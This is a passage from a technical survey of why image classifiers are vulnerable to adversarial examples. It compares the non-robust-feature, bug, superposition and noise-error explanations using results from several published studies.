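One objection is that the random labels could let a network learn from robust features. Suppose a visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack shifts it by 0.1 towards the new label. With random labels, the images labelled "cat" are half cats and half dogs, so the feature averages +0.1 among them and −0.1 among those labelled "dog", a difference the network could learn from. Goh, in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), trained a linear model on ten robust features alone and reached 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 images, so this leakage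 explains at least part of the 63.3%. With the fixed rule, the same test gave 6.8%, which is below chance, so leakage can't explain the 43.7%.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images haven't been altered. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new network trained only on those reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace argued that the wrong labels pass on information about the first network, and that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of this. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the labels pass on features. If the first network labels a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear against green, the second can learn that green suggests "frog". Wallace's result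 does mean that learning from mislabelled images doesn't prove the features are invisible, since green is visible. In the original experiment, the evidence that they are invisible is that the changes to the images were small.

Nakkiran's comment challenged the idea that all adversarial examples rely on useful features. He designed an attack to fool one network f without fooling ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, trained for the same task. For a target class t and true class y, it minimises

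L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these images. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The last two columns are for a new network trained on the altered images.

| Attack | Fools its own network | Gives the same wrong label on a new network | Test images given the correct label | Test images given the label the fixed rule assigns |
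|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples fool the network they were made for almost as well as standard ones do, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. He calls them "bugs", meaning flaws in one particular network that don't reflect the data. Even with PGD examples, the new network followed the visible objects more often than the hidden patterns. With L2 changes, it followed the hidden patterns more often, giving the correct label 33.2% of the time and the label set by the fixed rule, which matches the visible object, 27.3% of the time. The preference for non-robust features therefore depends on the attack.

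Engstrom and colleagues replied for the original team that removing any bugs would still leave the vulnerability from non-robust features. They said the team had never claimed that adversarial examples can't be bugs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that adversarial examples don't require learned features, since they also exist in networks with random, untrained weights.

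Crawford and colleagues measured how often each type occurs. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starts, attacked the original and checked whether the average output of the copies changed too. If it hardly changed, they counted the adversarial example as a bug. Small image changes produced many bugs in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, while larger ones mostly altered shared features. Bugs are also easy to disrupt with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. After these changes, 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label. Of the examples designed not to transfer to other networks, 4% kept it and 86% went back to the correct label.

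Features that are useful to an ordinary classifier aren't necessarily useful to networks trained in other ways. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) took images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them using four methods. One method used labels. In the other three, networks learned by comparing altered copies of an image, by filling in masked parts or by removing noise. Each network's score was its accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method achieves on normal images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts suited to one way of learning. They had extracted both sets of features from networks trained with labels, which may favour that method, but the robust features still carried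 over to the other methods.

### Features that share directions

Superposition, an idea from research on the inner workings of networks, offers a more mechanical explanation. A layer with d values can represent at most d features along perpendicular directions. If each feature is rarely present, the network can store many more by letting their directions overlap slightly. Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1. The network then reads feature j as

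aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

A feature's reading includes interference, which is the sum of the contributions from other features that overlap with it. Interference stays small on normal images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, raising all of those by 0.01 shifts its reading by 0.1, ten times as much as raising the feature itself by 0.01.

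In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether models are easier to attack when they use superposition, which means representing more features than they have dimensions. They used small models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the models packed in more of them and became easier to attack. In such toy models, vulnerability more than triples as superposition forms, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Adversarial training instead reduced the number of features per dimension.

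On a real classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They compared ResNet-18 networks that had been trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths. Nobody can count a real network's features directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders did this more accurately for the more robust networks, which suggests less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, but FGSM left it almost unchanged at 128.

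These measurements show that robust training is correlated with less superposition, but not that superposition made the ordinary network fragile. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests, based on toy models, that adversarial training makes the network drop features, and that superposition then falls because there are fewer features to store. The dropped features match the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues defined.

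Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more specific prediction. They built artificial classifiers in which a narrow layer forces the directions of the classes to overlap. If the matrix W turns the input into that layer's values, and w_s and w_t are the directions of the true and target classes, the best L2 attack is proportional to

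Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The changes that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the layer was wide enough for every class to have its own perpendicular direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

They then inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and attacked the modified models. An attack that turns a truck into a car also changes the logits for horse and ship, and the overlaps between class directions should predict by how much. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual changes for all classes except the true and target ones.

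| Dimensions per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 58.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 87.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 89.3% |

The CIFAR-10 prediction works best on a network with only two dimensions for ten classes, which is also by far the least accurate. Ordinary networks have many more dimensions (ResNet-18 has 512 before its output), yet ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers still have a robust accuracy of about zero. Stevinson and colleagues reply that a network may use few of its dimensions. Stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, cut the number their transformer effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. But with 29 in use, overlap between the classes predicted little. Overlap in earlier layers might explain more, but testing that requires identifying the features there. Stevinson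 and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

### Why attacks transfer

If two networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data, a change to those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the fixed-rule images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. Nakkiran's examples fit the same pattern, since they don't fool other networks and a new network learns nothing from them.

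Stevinson and colleagues attribute transfer to different networks overlapping their features in similar ways. In their artificial task, they varied how strongly the inputs were correlated. With independent inputs, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. In both explanations, transfer comes from structure in the data, but they differ on whether the networks share the features themselves or the way they store them.

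Szegedy and colleagues found that examples with the smallest possible change rarely fooled a second network, while larger changes in the same directions often did. The mixture of bugs and features may also explain this result, since the smallest changes are the most likely to exploit a flaw in a single network.

### Noise, texture and ordinary photographs

Adversarial examples seem strange partly because networks cope well with random noise. Ford and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that they follow from the errors networks still make in that noise. Suppose Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of 150,528 pixel values makes a network mislabel a picture 1% of the time. The noise has an L2 norm of about 39. If the class boundary is flat, a 1% error rate puts the boundary 2.33 standard deviations from the picture,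 a distance of 0.23. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary therefore needs a change about 170 times smaller than the noise. For the boundary to be 0.5 away, the error rate in the same noise would have to be about three in ten million.

This account doesn't require special pockets of error, because an adversarial example is just the nearest of the errors that noise occasionally causes. The calculation doesn't explain why the boundary is there. Engstrom and colleagues note that errors in noise can be a sign of non-robust features, although most researchers had seen such errors as a defect of the model.

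Networks also rely on cues that people can see but don't use in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, and that making them rely more on shape improved accuracy and robustness. A network with this bias might label a cat shape with elephant-skin texture as an elephant. In the Distill discussion, Hendrycks and Gilmer treated non-robust features as one case of a wider problem, in which models depend on superficial correlations that stop holding when the data change. Reliance on texture fits that description, but texture is visible, so this reliance doesn't by itself explain why changes of a few steps per pixel fool networks.

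Object detectors fail on ordinary photographs too. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents 7,934 unaltered images containing objects that leading detectors confidently mislabel. EfficientDet-D7's mean average precision (mAP) was 74.5% lower on these than on the standard COCO images. The drop is this large partly because the images were chosen for causing mistakes. Detectors that did better on COCO did not always do better on the new set.

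*Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) gives a fairer estimate of how well detectors work on unfamiliar scenes. It uses crowd workers' photographs of everyday objects, taken from varied angles and against varied backgrounds. EfficientDet's average precision fell 53%, from 51.2 on COCO to 23.9 on these photographs. Both results show that a model can be highly accurate on a familiar test set while depending heavily on how that set's images look. They don't show that the same features cause these errors and the errors under attack. Testing that would require changing the features and measuring both kinds of error.

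### What people see in the changes

Adversarial changes can affect people who see an image only briefly, which suggests that the changes don't only exploit flaws in particular networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues built targeted changes against several networks at once, with an added layer that imitates the retina, and showed people the pictures. Their accuracy fell by about 10% with viewing times of 60 to 70 milliseconds, according to *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023).

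To check whether accuracy fell only because the changes made the pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also made people choose between two wrong classes. People more often chose the class the attacker had targeted, so the changes carried some information about that class. The researchers suggest that a brief glimpse leaves the brain too little time to correct its first impression. They designed these changes to work on many models and on the human eye, so the result doesn't apply to every attack. But *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* reports recognisable features even in the changes that ordinary attacks produce, which is hard to reconcile with the description of non-robust features as incomprehensible to people.

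The input gradients of an ordinary network usually look like noise to people, while those of an adversarially trained one often trace the object. Ilyas and colleagues derive this effect for two classes with Gaussian features. In the earlier example, the class averages are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The most accurate linear classifier divides each average by its variance, which gives weights of (1, 10). Its gradient points almost entirely along the second feature, 79 degrees away from the line between the two classes. Adversarial training acts as if both variances were larger. Adding 1 to each changes the weights to (0.5, 0.099) and shrinks the angle to less than 6 degrees. The gradient then points almost directly from one class towards the other, so following it makes the image look more like the other class. Clear gradients don't prove that a model is robust,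 since the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence had them and was still broken.

### Which explanations can be true together

Linearity is compatible with both non-robust features and superposition, because linearity explains how small changes add up and the other two explain which changes matter. Nakkiran's attack finds bugs, while PGD mostly finds non-robust features, so those two accounts conflict only if one of them is meant to explain every adversarial example.

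The strongest form of the geometric argument conflicts with the other explanations. If high dimensions made adversarial examples inevitable for every classifier, neither different data nor different training could remove them. People are a counterexample at common perturbation budgets, since they still recognise most attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. The version in which real images form a thin surface is easier to reconcile with the other explanations, because it allows for robust classifiers and describes well where bugs might lie.

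The non-robust features and superposition explanations differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues argue that fragility depends on the data and on which changes the attacker may make. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the class. Giving a network more room to represent features, without changing its data, should therefore improve robustness under the superposition explanation but not under the non-robust features one. In the artificial task, which had no non-robust features, extra room removed the vulnerability completely. A test on photographs would have to separate the effect of extra room from the effect of new features that a larger network can learn.

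The explanations also call for different remedies. Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation protects specifically against bugs. This training method favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss, and it needs no adversarial examples. Non-robust features are harder to remove because they improve accuracy on normal images, so someone has to decide which useful patterns the network should ignore.
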